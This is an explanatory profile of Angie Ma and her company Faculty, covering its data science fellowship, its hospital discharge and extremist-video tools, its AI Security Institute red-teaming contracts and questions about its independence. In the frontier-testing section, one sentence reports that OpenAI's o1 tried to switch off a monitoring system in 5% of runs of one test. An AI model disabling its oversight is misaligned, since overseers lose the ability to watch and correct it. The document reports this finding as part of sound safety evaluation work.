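# Angie Ma of Faculty on responsible AI and its use in UK government

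## Angie Ma's career and the fellowship that became Faculty

Angie Ma is a British physicist and entrepreneur who co-founded Faculty, a London company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for businesses and public bodies. Faculty began in 2014 as a training course for scientists who wanted to leave university research. It grew into a consultancy and software firm with more than 400 staff, and since March 2026 it has belonged to Accenture, the multinational consulting group. Faculty's clients have included the National Health Service, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. It also tests advanced AI models for safety, partly for the UK government's AI Security Institute.

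Ma's views are of interest because, as a doctoral student, she came across the worry that very advanced AI might be dangerous, years before governments took it up. She then spent more than a decade at Faculty, which sells AI to government departments and other customers. But she has said little in public. Marc Warner, the chief executive, has usually spoken for the company, and neither his statements nor the company's are good evidence of what she thinks.

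### Before Faculty

Ma's first company failed. In the early 2000s online shops were slow, partly because their databases were badly organised, so she and a couple of friends set up a business to optimise the databases. They won a few customers and then fell out. Ma told Alejandro Cremades on his DealMakers podcast in about 2024 that the idea could have worked, but the founders had no work experience and did not know how to work as a team. After the business failed, she tried law because she was interested in philosophy, decided she would make "a lousy lawyer", and went back to physics.

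She earned her doctorate in physics and applied optics at University College London (UCL), according to UKTN's *Why AI is a double-edged sword in an election year* (2024). In her nanotechnology research, she developed optical detection methods for medical diagnosis.

About a year into her doctorate, she joined a community of people thinking about AI, particularly its safety. She told Cremades that this was sixteen or seventeen years earlier, which puts it around 2007. She said the technology "blew me away", and she realised she was studying the wrong subject. In Entrepreneur UK's *Tales from the Trenches* (2025), she added that the founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, had introduced her to AI during her PhD. If her dates are right, she met them before they set up DeepMind in 2010.

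She gives both accounts from memory, without naming the community or saying which of the founders she met. She did not go into safety research. She finished her doctorate in optics, and the company she helped to start spent its first years on commercial data science, drawing useful conclusions from large stores of business data. According to *Inspiring women*, a profile of her on the business site Startups, before Faculty she founded Data Science Lab, a community for data scientists that grew to more than 2,000 active members.

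### Two meanings of "AI safety"

People use "AI safety" for two different concerns, and Faculty sells services for both. In the circles where Ma first heard the term, it most likely referred to risks from very advanced AI. A system at least as capable as people might pursue aims its makers never intended, or someone might use it to do harm on a large scale. Businesses that install AI in an office or a hospital usually mean that the system is reliable and fair in daily use. A credit-scoring program that rejects creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood is unsafe only in this second sense.

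Accenture mixed the two meanings of safety when it announced that it was buying Faculty. In the announcement, reprinted in AI Spectrum India's *Accenture to acquire Faculty to scale AI capabilities*, Accenture describes safety as part of every stage of building a system, from development and validation to monitoring. In the next sentence, it describes Faculty's work with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and its safety assessments of general-purpose models with the AI Security Institute. Milburn (2026), in *Accenture acquires Faculty to enhance AI offerings*, also uses the everyday meaning, giving bias as an example of what Faculty's safety services deal with.

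Ma's early interest in the risks of advanced AI is not evidence that Faculty's everyday systems work well, because the two require different kinds of checks and a firm could be good at either and poor at the other. Testers check a credit-scoring program by comparing its decisions with what happened to real applicants, but they check a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities by trying to make it do things that no customer has asked for.

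### The Fellowship

The Fellowship, Faculty's original business, grew out of the founders' difficulty in finding other work. By 2013 Ma had decided against a research career. She found research stimulating, but she wanted to do something with more effect and see results sooner. She and Warner, also a physicist, had no experience outside universities and were, as she told Cremades, "pretty unemployable". Warner, then on a research fellowship at Harvard, came across an American boot camp that helped academics move into industry. Britain had nothing like it, Ma said, so they decided to start one and planned to attend it themselves, though they never did.

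Ma does not name the American course. The Data Incubator, a US company, ran a similar one. According to Hertz Foundation's *Faces of the Foundation*, the company's programme lasted eight weeks and was free for fellows because the employers who hired them paid.

Ma explained the reasoning behind the British version in an interview for O'Reilly's *Turning Ph.D.s into industrial data scientists*, whose author was an adviser to the company. She said universities produce about ten times as many PhD graduates and postdoctoral researchers as there are professorial jobs, though she did not say which jobs she counted as professorial, and the ratio depends a good deal on that. Meanwhile, businesses complain that they cannot find analytical people. By her account, they do not simply hire the surplus scientists because doing so is risky. Hiring is expensive, and a hiring mistake is even more expensive.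 An employer can see that a physicist is clever but cannot tell whether that will carry over to a commercial problem.

On this account, the scientists lack some skills, but the larger obstacle is that employers lack evidence, and the programme is designed accordingly. It opens with two weeks of lectures and workshops on machine learning methods, databases, distributed computing, data visualisation and business skills. Each fellow then spends six weeks on a real project for a host company, with a mentor from Faculty, and presents the result to possible employers at a "Demo Day". The host can therefore watch the candidate work before deciding whether to offer a permanent job, an arrangement Ma calls "try before you buy".

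Ma told O'Reilly that London, unlike the United States, had few big technology companies where data science was already routine, so her staff worked with each host to turn a loosely defined business problem into a project that a fellow could finish in the time available.

Communication training was a large part of the fellowship from the start. Fellows gave practice presentations every week, and companies came in to discuss their problems in consulting workshops. Ma regarded communication skills as a craft that people learn by doing, and said that these skills often determined whether a company hired someone.

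The host companies pay for all this through a fixed fee, and the fellows pay nothing. Ma's commercial argument is that a free course can recruit the best people. In late 2015 she told the London Centre for Nanotechnology, in *LCN Scientists launch Data Science Fellowship*, that she also wanted more scientists to know that this career was open to them and to use their skills for the benefit of society. By 2026 fellows also earned the London Living Wage for the full eight weeks.

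In the same 2015 article, Ma claimed, "Scientists already have 90% of the skills required to be a data scientist." She gave no basis for the figure, which reads more as encouragement to applicants than as a measurement. It also seems at odds with what she told O'Reilly, that scientists work with antiquated tools and on esoteric problems, know too narrow a range of machine learning methods, and get little practice in dealing with business people. The two statements could both be true if the missing 10% is what employers care about most. The claim is also easier to believe of the people Faculty admits than of scientists in general, because Faculty looks for applicants who can already program, preferably in Python, and who know some statistical learning theory, and it gives them a coding test and an interview.

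The fellowship had fifty alumni at the end of 2015, after its first three rounds, and about 300 by 2021. Ma put the total at more than 500 in her interview with Cremades. The figure on Faculty's *Fellowship* page for the spring 2025 round was lower, at over 450, perhaps because nobody had updated it. By either count the programme is small, at roughly fifty people a year over its first decade.

On that 2025 page, Faculty claimed that host companies hire more than 95% of fellows and that fellows take an average of five weeks to secure a job. It did not say which years or how many people these figures cover, and it has an obvious interest in them. Even if the figures are exact, they do not show how much the course adds, because people who can pass the coding test and interview might well have found data science jobs without it. Only a comparison with similar applicants who missed a place would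 settle this. If hosts do keep nearly everyone, that lends some support to Ma's diagnosis, since it suggests that employers had been too wary of scientists, or at least of scientists as carefully chosen as these. The programme has also won a Princess Royal Training Award, a British prize for employers' training schemes, which is an outside opinion of its quality but does not measure what happens to the fellows.

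The Fellowship is still running. *Faculty Fellowship Programme*, Faculty's advertisement as reposted on the job site Hunt UK Visa Sponsors, lists a round planned for 5 October to 27 November 2026. On its *Fellowship* page, Faculty also announces a first Australian group, due to start in Western Australia in January 2027, with Brisbane, Melbourne and Sydney to follow.

### From a course to a consultancy

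The founders registered their company on 3 February 2014 as Advanced Skills Initiative Limited, a name it kept until February 2019, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED (08873131)*. It traded as ASI, then as ASI Data Science, before it became Faculty. Its registered lines of business still include "technical and vocational secondary education", along with software development and IT consultancy.

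Accounts differ on who the founders were. Most name Ma, Warner and Andrew Brookes, who became chief technology officer. In 2015, the London Centre for Nanotechnology, where Ma and Warner had both been doctoral students, instead named Daniel Hulme as the third founder. Hulme was then a computer science lecturer at UCL. Big Data Week's speaker biography, *Daniel Hulme*, also lists him as co-founder of "the ASI that transitions scientists into industry". He may have belonged to the training venture but not to the consultancy that came out of it, though this is a guess.

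The course gave the young company an income and a reason to talk to businesses about their data, both of which most start-ups lack. It began to take on projects of its own, and in 2016 it started to build its first product, Sherlock ML, a platform on which a client's data scientists could work without first having to assemble their own tools. By about 2017 the company had completed more than 150 projects, and its clients included easyJet and the BBC. During the 2016 referendum it had also worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union.

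Ma told Cremades that the company raised outside money mainly to develop its product and that, because it already had revenue, it could be selective about its investors. The first sizeable round, in November 2016, raised £1.5 million from investors including the venture capital firm LocalGlobe and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype. Tallinn is also a prominent funder of research into catastrophic risks from AI, but the company he invested in here was a consultancy that also ran a training course. Guardian Media Group Ventures also invested. In 2021 the Apax Digital Fund led a £30 million round, and by January 2024 the company had raised £40 million in all and employed more than 320 people, as UKTN's *Faculty founder* (2024) reported.

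By then the Fellowship was a sideline. Faculty turned over £41.73 million in the year to March 2025, up 29% on the year before, and had 372 employees, according to Endole's *Faculty Science Limited*, a profile based on company filings.

Accenture agreed to buy Faculty on 6 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) presented the deal as part of the consultancy's effort to recast itself as a leader in AI. Neither company has disclosed the price, but two of Faculty's investors, Apax Digital and Mercuri, told the Financial Times that the deal valued Faculty at more than $1 billion (about £740 million). *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* repeats this figure, though investors who have just sold have reason to give a flattering one. The sale closed on 16 March.

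### Ma's roles, and her position since the sale

Ma was president of Faculty when she spoke to O'Reilly, then chief operating officer, and later chief people officer, in charge of hiring and staff. She had left both of those last two posts by February 2024, when UKTN introduced her only as co-founder. The Org's *Angie Ma*, a profile from her time as chief people officer, credits her with starting the Fellowship, overseeing many data science projects and training executives in charge of AI strategy. So she talks about putting AI to use mainly as someone who recruited, taught and managed the people who built the systems, while Brookes was in charge of the technology.

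It is not clear what Ma has done since the sale. When Accenture (2026) completed the purchase, it made Warner its chief technology officer, with a seat on its Global Management Committee, and kept him as head of Faculty, but it announced no post for Ma. She had been a director of Faculty since the day it was registered, and still was in January 2026, before the deal closed. Companies House's *Se Miao Angie MA* lists her as a director of the charity Target Ovarian Cancer since February 2024. London Tech Week's undated speaker biography, *Dr Angie Ma*, describes her as Faculty's co-founder and a start-up investor and mentor.

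## What Ma says responsible AI requires, and the public projects she cites

Ma made most of her public comments about using AI in a few interviews in 2024 and 2025. She gives some short principles and describes two public projects she regards as successes. One is a tool that helps Welsh hospitals plan when patients can go home, and the other, which Faculty built with the Home Office, detects Islamic State videos. Her principles are hard to dispute or test, but the projects are documented.

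### Her advice to organisations

In January 2024 UKTN ran an interview with Ma under the headline "AI should be explainable and human-first". AI is explainable if people can find out why it gave a particular result. Faculty calls AI human-first if its makers design it around the people who use it or whose lives it affects.

She used the second phrase again in March 2025, when she told Entrepreneur UK that AI was one of the few tools that could help Britain stay competitive. AI would play a large part in improving public services and productivity, she said, "but it must only be used in a safe, connected and human-first way". She did not explain what she meant by "connected". She called people skills "non-negotiable" for staff because Faculty's teams have to work closely with customers to build systems that people trust.

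Ma's fullest advice is about hype. She told Alejandro Cremades in about 2024 that AI had gone from a niche subject for technology chiefs to the main topic in boardrooms, while leaders were unsure what to do with it. As a result, she said, they rushed to install many tools, chased short-term gains and got little value. She would rather they made a few strategic investments that change how the organisation works. In February 2024 she told UKTN, more mildly, that the rush was exciting but businesses risked "getting caught up in the hype cycle".

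This advice suits Faculty, which builds custom systems for large organisations and would gain if they bought fewer off-the-shelf tools, though it may still be right. But Ma also told Cremades that three out of four executives think they might go out of business if they do not scale up AI within five years, and fear of that kind drives much of the rush to adopt it. She gave no source. Accenture had published the same figure in 2019, so if hers came from there, the five-year period had nearly ended when she spoke.

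Ma offers no test for telling a strategic investment from expensive hype before paying for it, though her examples hint at one. She told Cremades that generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, had captured everyone's imagination, but that the most useful applications were "probably less sexy". Her example was hospital discharge, where the problem was costly and familiar long before anyone proposed AI as the answer.

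Ma told UKTN on a podcast in February 2024 that the public was right to be concerned about the part AI plays in democracy. She accepted that deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated recordings of people, were a threat, but she also saw an "opportunity" for AI to improve education in the democratic process. The threat was already familiar in 2024, but UKTN's summary of the podcast includes no example of the opportunity.

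### Explainable to whom?

"Explainable" could mean several things, and Ma did not discuss the subject with Cremades or Entrepreneur UK. If a system predicts that a patient will be in hospital for nineteen days, a nurse may want to know why the number is so high for this patient. A hospital manager may want to know how often such predictions are right, and an auditor whether they are worse for some groups of patients than for others. A developer can answer one of these questions without answering the rest. For example, a list of the factors that counted most, such as age and earlier admissions, would answer the nurse's question but wouldn't show that nineteen days is a good estimate.

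"Human-first" is similarly incomplete, because the people concerned can want different things. Managers and patients on the waiting list want beds freed. The patient in the bed wants to go home, but only once it is safe. A tool could serve managers and waiting patients well while serving the patient in the bed badly.

Faculty has gone into more detail as a company, in a report with the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. Jeegar Kakkad, the institute's director of government innovation, summarised the report in Baringa's *What will increasing automation mean for civil service leaders of the future?* The report proposed a digital assistant for citizens, AI helpers for civil servants, a computer model of the country for trying out policies, and a unit in 10 Downing Street to drive the work. The systems would be predictable, explainable, accountable, reversible and sensitive to difficult cases.

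### Hospital discharge in Wales

Ma told Cremades that patients who are well enough to leave take up about a third of hospital beds in Wales, because somebody must first talk to their family or arrange social care.

A predicted discharge date helps because staff can make these arrangements during treatment. If a patient needs fourteen days of treatment and a care package takes ten days to set up, staff who begin on day fourteen will send the patient home on day twenty-four. Staff who know the likely date can begin on day four and save ten days. The prediction has to be roughly right. If the date is too early, a care home holds a place for someone who is still ill, and if it is too late, the patient still waits in hospital for care to be arranged.

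The podcast's automatic transcript gets the hospitals' name wrong, at one point giving "wild dogs and hospitals", but Ma almost certainly said Hywel Dda, the health board for west Wales. Faculty installed a discharge tool called Frontier there. According to Patient Safety Learning's *AI cure for bed blocking can predict hospital stay*, the software estimates how long each patient will stay from data such as age, medical conditions and earlier admissions, and the board tested it at four hospitals. Nurses there said it had "revolutionised" their ability to discharge people on time.

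Faculty's *Frontier Discharge Management* (2022), which presents the business case, describes how staff had relied on paper notes and hurried meetings and had little confidence in their own estimates of when patients would leave. A senior nurse manager said it could take two hours to gather the information and make a plan for one patient. Frontier estimates a discharge date on admission, then asks staff about the patient's needs and uses their answers to sort simple discharges from complex ones. Hospital and community teams then work from the same timeline. This fits Ma's principles fairly well, since the software supplies a date and a shared record, and people still decide who goes home.

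The figures for its benefits differ a good deal:

| Source | Fall in delays | Beds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, forecast in 2022 | Not given | 3,000 bed days a year | £1.4 million a year |
| Faculty, first 12 months of use | 32% | About 85 beds | £12.5 million a year |
| Cremades, interview with Ma, about 2024 | 35% | Not given | "Forty millions", period not given |

The second row comes from Faculty's *Optimising capacity and cutting costs with our AI model*. Eighty-five beds at £400 a day each come to about £12.4 million a year. Faculty adds that this is not a cash saving, because the hospitals kept the beds open and used them for other patients. Ma called her figure a saving without that qualification. Her 35% is close to Faculty's 32%, but her forty million is more than three times Faculty's annual figure. She may have said "fourteen", which the transcription software could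 easily have misheard as "forty".

The first two rows differ roughly tenfold, since 85 beds over a year are about 31,000 bed days. Either Faculty had been very cautious in its 2022 forecast or something besides the software was freeing beds. Faculty says readers should consider other causes, including a major incident in August 2023 over RAAC, a lightweight concrete that can fail without warning. The board was also changing how its staff worked. In Faculty's *Presenting the opportunities of operational AI to Life Sciences Hub Wales*, the hub's chief executive, Cari-Anne Quinn, describes Frontier's predictions as working "alongside a programme of change management work across the health board".

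The 32% seems to come from comparing the hospitals before and after the rollout, which cannot separate these causes. The board could have learned more by introducing Frontier at two hospitals first and comparing them over the same months with the two still waiting.

To test the predictions themselves, Faculty compared them with a simple rule that gives every new patient the ward's median stay. Faculty reported that Frontier's predictions on admission were accurate for 80% of inpatients and, for patients who stayed 21 days or more, 10% better than the rule's. It did not say how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate.

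The simple rule is also a weak baseline for long stays. On a ward where the median stay is six days, it predicts six days even for patients who stay three weeks, for whom early planning matters most. Frontier correctly classified 73% of long-stay patients on admission, but Faculty gave no figure for how often it classified short stays as long.

No independent evaluation of the benefits appears to exist. The closest is an internal audit by the NHS Wales audit service, which Hywel Dda University Health Board attached to its *Urgent and Emergency Care Discharge Management Update* (2025). In October 2024 the auditors visited ten wards across the four hospitals and checked the records in Frontier. Of 174 patients, 41 had not been classed as simple or complex within 24 hours of appearing on the system. The auditors then looked at 50 patients in detail. Seven had no discharge pathway, the category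 that tells staff what support a patient will need, and another 15 had one that did not seem to match their condition. Four had no expected discharge date, although the system is supposed to generate one automatically.

The auditors gave the discharge process "limited assurance", the second-lowest of their four grades. They were judging how staff planned and recorded discharges, so the grade shows how Frontier could fall short in ordinary use, not that its predictions were poor or that it freed no beds. An earlier audit had recommended that ward staff keep Frontier consistent with their whiteboards, and that the board investigate poor Wi-Fi that might be limiting access to it in some clinical areas. If nurses have to enter the same information twice and the connection is bad, some will not do it, however good the model is. The board began monthly checks and extra training, and reported that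 the records were improving.

The same paper reports that the board received 203 complaints and other concerns about discharge in 2024, up from 164 in 2023. The most common reason in both years was that a discharge had been inappropriate or unsafe, though the board did not uphold many of these after investigation. Nobody has linked these complaints and concerns to Frontier. But Faculty's headline figures cover only beds and money, and a human-first evaluation would also have to measure whether patients went home safely.

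By 2024 the board was buying another system. Hywel Dda University Health Board's *Patient Flow and eObservations Full Business Case* (2024) states that its processes and digital tools were "not optimised for patient flow" and relied too much on paper. After a competitive tender, the board chose a system from Alcidion, a health software company, costing about £8.5 million over seven years. The system would also record patients' vital signs. The board expected better discharge planning and patient flow to save at least £3.4 million a year once the system was fully in use. The board's *Patient record systems* (2025) states that the contract runs until March 2030. The board has not said whether the new system replaces Frontier, but it evidently did not think Frontier had solved the problem.

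Ma's principles also depend on the customer, because a supplier can deliver an explainable, easy-to-use system to an organisation that has not decided who should check it. In April 2025, more than two years after the Frontier trial, Hywel Dda University Health Board's digital director wrote in *Current use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) that the board's use of AI was "currently not governed or fully understood". The consultancy CGI, itself a supplier to the board, then carried out a review and reported in the board's *Review of Organisational Artificial Intelligence (AI) Readiness* (2026) that there was a sign-off process for AI in clinical use but still no general AI policy. These remarks cover all the board's AI, and neither paper singles out Frontier.

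### The Home Office video detector

Ma's other example is software that the Home Office and Faculty, then called ASI Data Science, announced in February 2018. It could recognise Islamic State propaganda videos so that websites could block them at upload. "Tech giants said it couldn't be done. But Faculty proved otherwise," Ma told Entrepreneur UK in 2025. She said the software could "detect and remove extremist content within two hours".

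The Home Office said that in tests the software detected 94% of the propaganda. It said the software wrongly flags 0.005% of harmless videos, or 50 in every million. Entrepreneur UK repeats the 94% figure but describes these false positives only as "minimal".

Whether 50 in a million is minimal depends on how rare the propaganda is. Suppose a site receives one million uploads, of which 100 are Islamic State videos. The software catches 94 of them and wrongly flags about 50 harmless videos, so about two-thirds of its 144 flags are correct. If only ten of the million are propaganda, it catches about nine and still flags about 50 harmless videos, so five in six flags are wrong. Either way, there are few flags for a person to check, and the Home Office expected people to check them. Ma's phrase "detect and remove" omits this review. Without it, the software would also delete the harmless videos,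 perhaps including news reports or research that use the same footage, which would be hard to call human-first.

The test results are also weak evidence of how well the software would catch uploaders who try to evade it. Wired reported on the day of the announcement that Islamic State could easily evade the software. A detector that does very well on existing videos can do much worse once the people who make them adapt.

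In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that no company had adopted the tool, although it was free. Large platforms were building their own detectors, and a small site may see too little propaganda to justify installing one, so the lack of adoption does not prove that the software was bad. Ma may well be right that Faculty built something the technology companies had called impossible.

But she told Entrepreneur UK that the project showed the value of "building AI for real-world operational needs", and did not mention either report. Her complaint about hype is that organisations acquire AI tools and get little value from them. The same complaint could be made about the detector, which no website had installed a year after its launch.

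## Faculty's work for the UK AI Security Institute

Planning hospital discharges and detecting videos are everyday uses of AI. Faculty also works on the worry that Ma came across as a doctoral student, that very advanced AI could be dangerous. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for the British government and for the companies that make them. (The term has nothing to do with Frontier, Faculty's hospital software.)

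### An early start

Faculty set up a research group on AI safety when it thought the greatest dangers were probably a long way off. *Safety from the start*, an undated Faculty blog post, explains why with a comparison. If an asteroid were going to hit the Earth in a few decades, people would put scientists to work at once rather than wait until the last moment. The author thinks the same applies to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Starting early would also leave time for a public debate about the ethical questions, which technologists should not settle alone.

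The author sees a weakness in the comparison, because scientists understand asteroids but nobody knows what technology a superintelligence would use. Someone who tried to make cars safe before they were invented might have worked on horseshoes with a better grip. The author replies that nobody can be sure of working on the right technology until a superintelligence exists, and by then it is too late. The author also expects some safety tools to carry over to more complex systems, especially those that explain a model's decisions or keep it reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The second reply is better, because the first would justify early work on almost anything.

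In practice the group started with short-term problems. Faculty expected to wait about five years for any commercial benefit, but it came sooner because ordinary customers also wanted models that were fair, reliable, private and explainable. These qualities are mostly safety in the everyday sense, so it is hard to tell how far this research prepared Faculty to look for dangerous abilities in frontier models. The post also compares a trained model, which could do only one task, to clay fired into a fixed shape. General-purpose models have since made that comparison obsolete, which strengthens the case for starting the research early.

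Ma did not write the post, since its author studied quantum mechanics as a doctoral student and her doctorate was in optics. It is unclear whether she has ever spoken publicly about Faculty's safety research or its testing of frontier models. She was a director while Faculty took on the government contracts described below, so she shared responsibility for them.

### Why the government hired outside testers

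The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies the risks of advanced AI so that governments can keep the public safe. It began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, as techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* explains. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that its work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

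In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that governments should be involved in testing because a "neutral third party" needed to develop the tests, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework". A developer knows its own model best, but it also wants to release it.

When Ian Hogarth became the Taskforce's chair in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. By 30 October, the research team had a combined 150 years of experience. Even so, in its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described persuading leading researchers to join as its hardest challenge and admitted, "We can't compete on compensation". It also had a deadline, because Britain was hosting the first international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November.

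A contract let the Taskforce use a company's specialists for a few months without recruiting them. This suits red-teaming, in which testers look for ways a system could fail or be misused. Red-teaming requires people who understand the models and people who know a field such as biology well enough to judge whether an answer would help someone do harm. A small government team is unlikely to have experts in every field.

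### Faculty's three contracts

Faculty signed its first contract with the Taskforce, worth £487,325, on 5 September 2023. *AI Safety Research Services*, a notice on the government's procurement website, Find Tender, describes the work only as having a "link to a unique capability Faculty have". The department awarded the contract without competition, under a rule that allows this when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can provide a service. It did not say what the capability was, so outsiders cannot judge whether the claim was true.

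Two days later, the Frontier AI Taskforce published its first progress report. The report listed the research group ARC Evals and the security firm Trail of Bits among the Taskforce's initial partners, but did not list Faculty. The contract became public on 4 October, when Find a Tender published the notice. By 20 October the Taskforce had named Faculty, Advai and Gryphon Scientific as partners, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023). The second progress report, published ten days later, lists Faculty among 11 partners.

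The second contract was the largest, at £1,054,475 for the three months from 11 January 2024. It covered several kinds of misuse and the strength of models' safeguards. Contracts Finder (2024), another official website, records it as a direct award, meaning the department gave it to Faculty without competing bids. The notice includes no reason.

The third ran from 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 and was worth £298,630. AISI wanted a partner to examine the defences of selected closed-source models, whose developers keep the underlying files private. The notice on Contracts Finder (2024) calls the partner a "significant strategic collaborator" of AISI's safeguards team. This time the department used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers from which it can buy directly or after a small competition. It probably held a competition, since it set a closing date in September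 and made the award in October, but the notice does not specify. The department had expected to pay between £298,000 and £900,000, and Faculty's price was at the bottom of that range.

The three contracts total about £1.84 million, and the department awarded 84% of that without competition. They were a small part of Faculty's business, and the third was worth less than 1% of its turnover in the year to March 2025.

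### Contracts that went to others

In March 2024 the department signed a red-teaming contract with Turing Innovations Limited, eventually worth £160,750. According to Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024), published that April, the department again skipped competition on the grounds that only this supplier could do the work, as it had said of Faculty. Both claims could be true if the two jobs were different enough, but the published descriptions are too short to tell.

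A larger contract, worth up to £5.3 million, went to Smarter Society for £2.3 million. Contracts Finder (2025) published the notice in October 2025, after the work had run from October 2024 to March 2025. Smarter Society was hired to administer a fund through which AISI paid outside groups to build many more tests of dangerous abilities. The notice does not name those groups, so Faculty may have received some of the money.

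By 2025 AISI had plenty of suppliers to choose from. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, for a contract worth up to £5 million, which Rethink Priorities UK won. The department gave quality 70% of the marks and price 20%. The contract was for testing models' cyber abilities and how well they act on their own, so the bidders could not necessarily have done Faculty's earlier work. Still, the number of bids makes it harder to believe that only one company can do a given piece of testing.

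No AISI contract with Faculty from 2026 seems to be public. Contracts Finder (2026) records a £348,959 award that year concerning risks from using AI in critical national infrastructure, but Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* names the supplier as RAND Europe. Faculty may still have newer work, since the notice for the Smarter Society contract appeared a year after that contract began.

### What the testing found

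The government does not appear to have published any findings under Faculty's name. Government Transformation's *Frontier AI Taskforce creates safety research team* reported that results from the contracts with Faculty, Advai and Gryphon Scientific would feed into roundtable discussions with civil society groups and others. It makes sense to keep some results private, because a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help people get round it. But AISI could still tell the public whether the work was worth the money by publishing a general summary without the methods.

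Two AI developers have publicly acknowledged Faculty's help. A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's card for o1, a model released in December 2024, names Faculty among six red-teaming organisations in its acknowledgements (OpenAI, 2024). The card also has sections on what three of the others, Apollo Research, METR and Gray Swan, did and found. Apollo, for example, reported that o1 tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5% of runs of one test. The card mentions Faculty only in the acknowledgements, so it is generous to say, as Faculty's job advertisement *Senior Research Scientist* does, that the card "featured" its testing work.

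Faculty's part in testing Meta's model Muse Spark is much better documented. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, names Faculty as one of four organisations that consulted on chemical and biological risks. Faculty helped Meta build two sets of tests.

The first set measures how well a model handles complex computing tasks in biology that have both legitimate and harmful uses. In its safety report, Meta gave results for five of the tasks and concluded that Muse Spark matched or beat rival models on all but one, although OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored higher on all five in Meta's own results. The mistake errs on the side of caution, since a higher score means the model could do more harm.

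The second set has 44 tasks, based on the obstacles that normally stop someone from carrying out a chemical or biological attack. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta treated answers that earned at least half the marks as possibly helpful to an attacker. A version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training reached that level on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks and half of the 16 biological ones. On the remaining 13, which cover planning and other practical matters, it did so 92% of the time.

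These results contributed to Meta's judgment that Muse Spark without safeguards was "high risk" for chemical and biological harm. Meta added safeguards and released the model only after rating the remaining risk as moderate or lower. But Meta wrote that experts disagreed about how to design the tasks and what score should cause concern. Although Faculty helped to design the tests, Meta ran them and decided what the results meant. Meta describes Faculty's work as consultancy, whereas it describes separate work by Apollo Research as "independent third-party testing".

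### Is Faculty independent?

Faculty does not build frontier models, so it is not testing its own products when it tests them for the government. But it also works for companies that do build them, and it has resold OpenAI's models. If it found a serious weakness in a client's model while working for AISI, it could lose future business by reporting it bluntly. Nobody has shown that Faculty ever softened a finding, but the findings are not public, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it had.

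Faculty's work for AISI and its work for OpenAI may have overlapped in late 2024. OpenAI gave outside testers access to versions of o1 in August and September, and again from October to early December. Faculty began its third government contract, on the safeguards of closed-source models, on 11 November. OpenAI's leading models are closed-source, and AISI also tested o1 before its release. It is not public which models Faculty examined for AISI, when it worked for OpenAI, or whether the same staff did both.

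Some of Faculty's incentives favour the developers, but it also sells safety services, so it gains when customers believe that AI is risky. This could make it an overcautious tester, which would be less dangerous than a lenient one but no more neutral.

In Faculty's defence, the people who know most about testing frontier models have often learned it by working with the companies that make them. The Frontier AI Taskforce treated such experience as a qualification, and mentioned ARC Evals' earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic when it introduced the group as a partner. Gryphon Scientific, which became a partner at the same time as Faculty, later helped OpenAI write biological risk questions for o1. If the Taskforce had banned anyone who had worked for a developer, it would have lost several of its best testers at a time when it could not hire enough of its own. This argument is weaker now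 than it was in 2023, because AISI can attract 18 bids for one contract.

Faculty presents its work for both AI developers and governments as a strength. Its *AI Safety & Governance* says that "leading labs and governments" trust Faculty to evaluate frontier models. Its homepage quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling Faculty a "natural and wonderful partner" and praising its red-teaming. Altman's praise suggests that developers find Faculty's work useful, but it doesn't show that Faculty is independent of them.

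AISI has not replied directly either, as far as is known, but it sees itself as more than an inspector. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes AISI's voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. AISI said this work was meant to help governments understand the risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Faculty's links with developers do little harm to the second purpose, because a developer that wants to repair its safeguards has good reason to want the weaknesses found. The links matter much more if the government uses the results to hold companies to account or to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

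The Taskforce said its appointments would follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy, but that commitment did not cover its suppliers. The contracts with Faculty may include their own rules, though none appear in the published notices. AISI could require its testers to disclose which developers have paid them recently, and give the work on those developers' models to someone else. Reassigning work this way would have been impossible in September 2023, when the department said it had only one possible supplier, but it should be fairly easy with 18 bidders.

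## Faculty's political links, government contracts and defence work

People questioned Faculty's independence long before it tested frontier models, first over its work in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The criticism grew during the pandemic, when several of the company's old contacts were in government and departments hired it without inviting rival bids. Ma has said very little about this in public, so nearly all the replies come from the company or its lawyers.

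### The referendum and Dominic Cummings

Vote Leave paid Faculty £114,000 in 2016. Dominic Cummings, who ran the campaign, hired the company to model referendum data, according to The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*. Paul describes the work as polling analysis in *UK Gov Contract Awarded to Vote Leave AI Firm, Faculty*. Neither account explains what Faculty found or how Vote Leave used the analysis.

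In May 2017 the Observer reported links between Faculty and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later became notorious for exploiting the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Staff had moved between the two companies, which had also held joint events. Faculty began by placing scientists with other firms, so some movement of staff is unsurprising. The links do not show that Faculty used the Facebook data.

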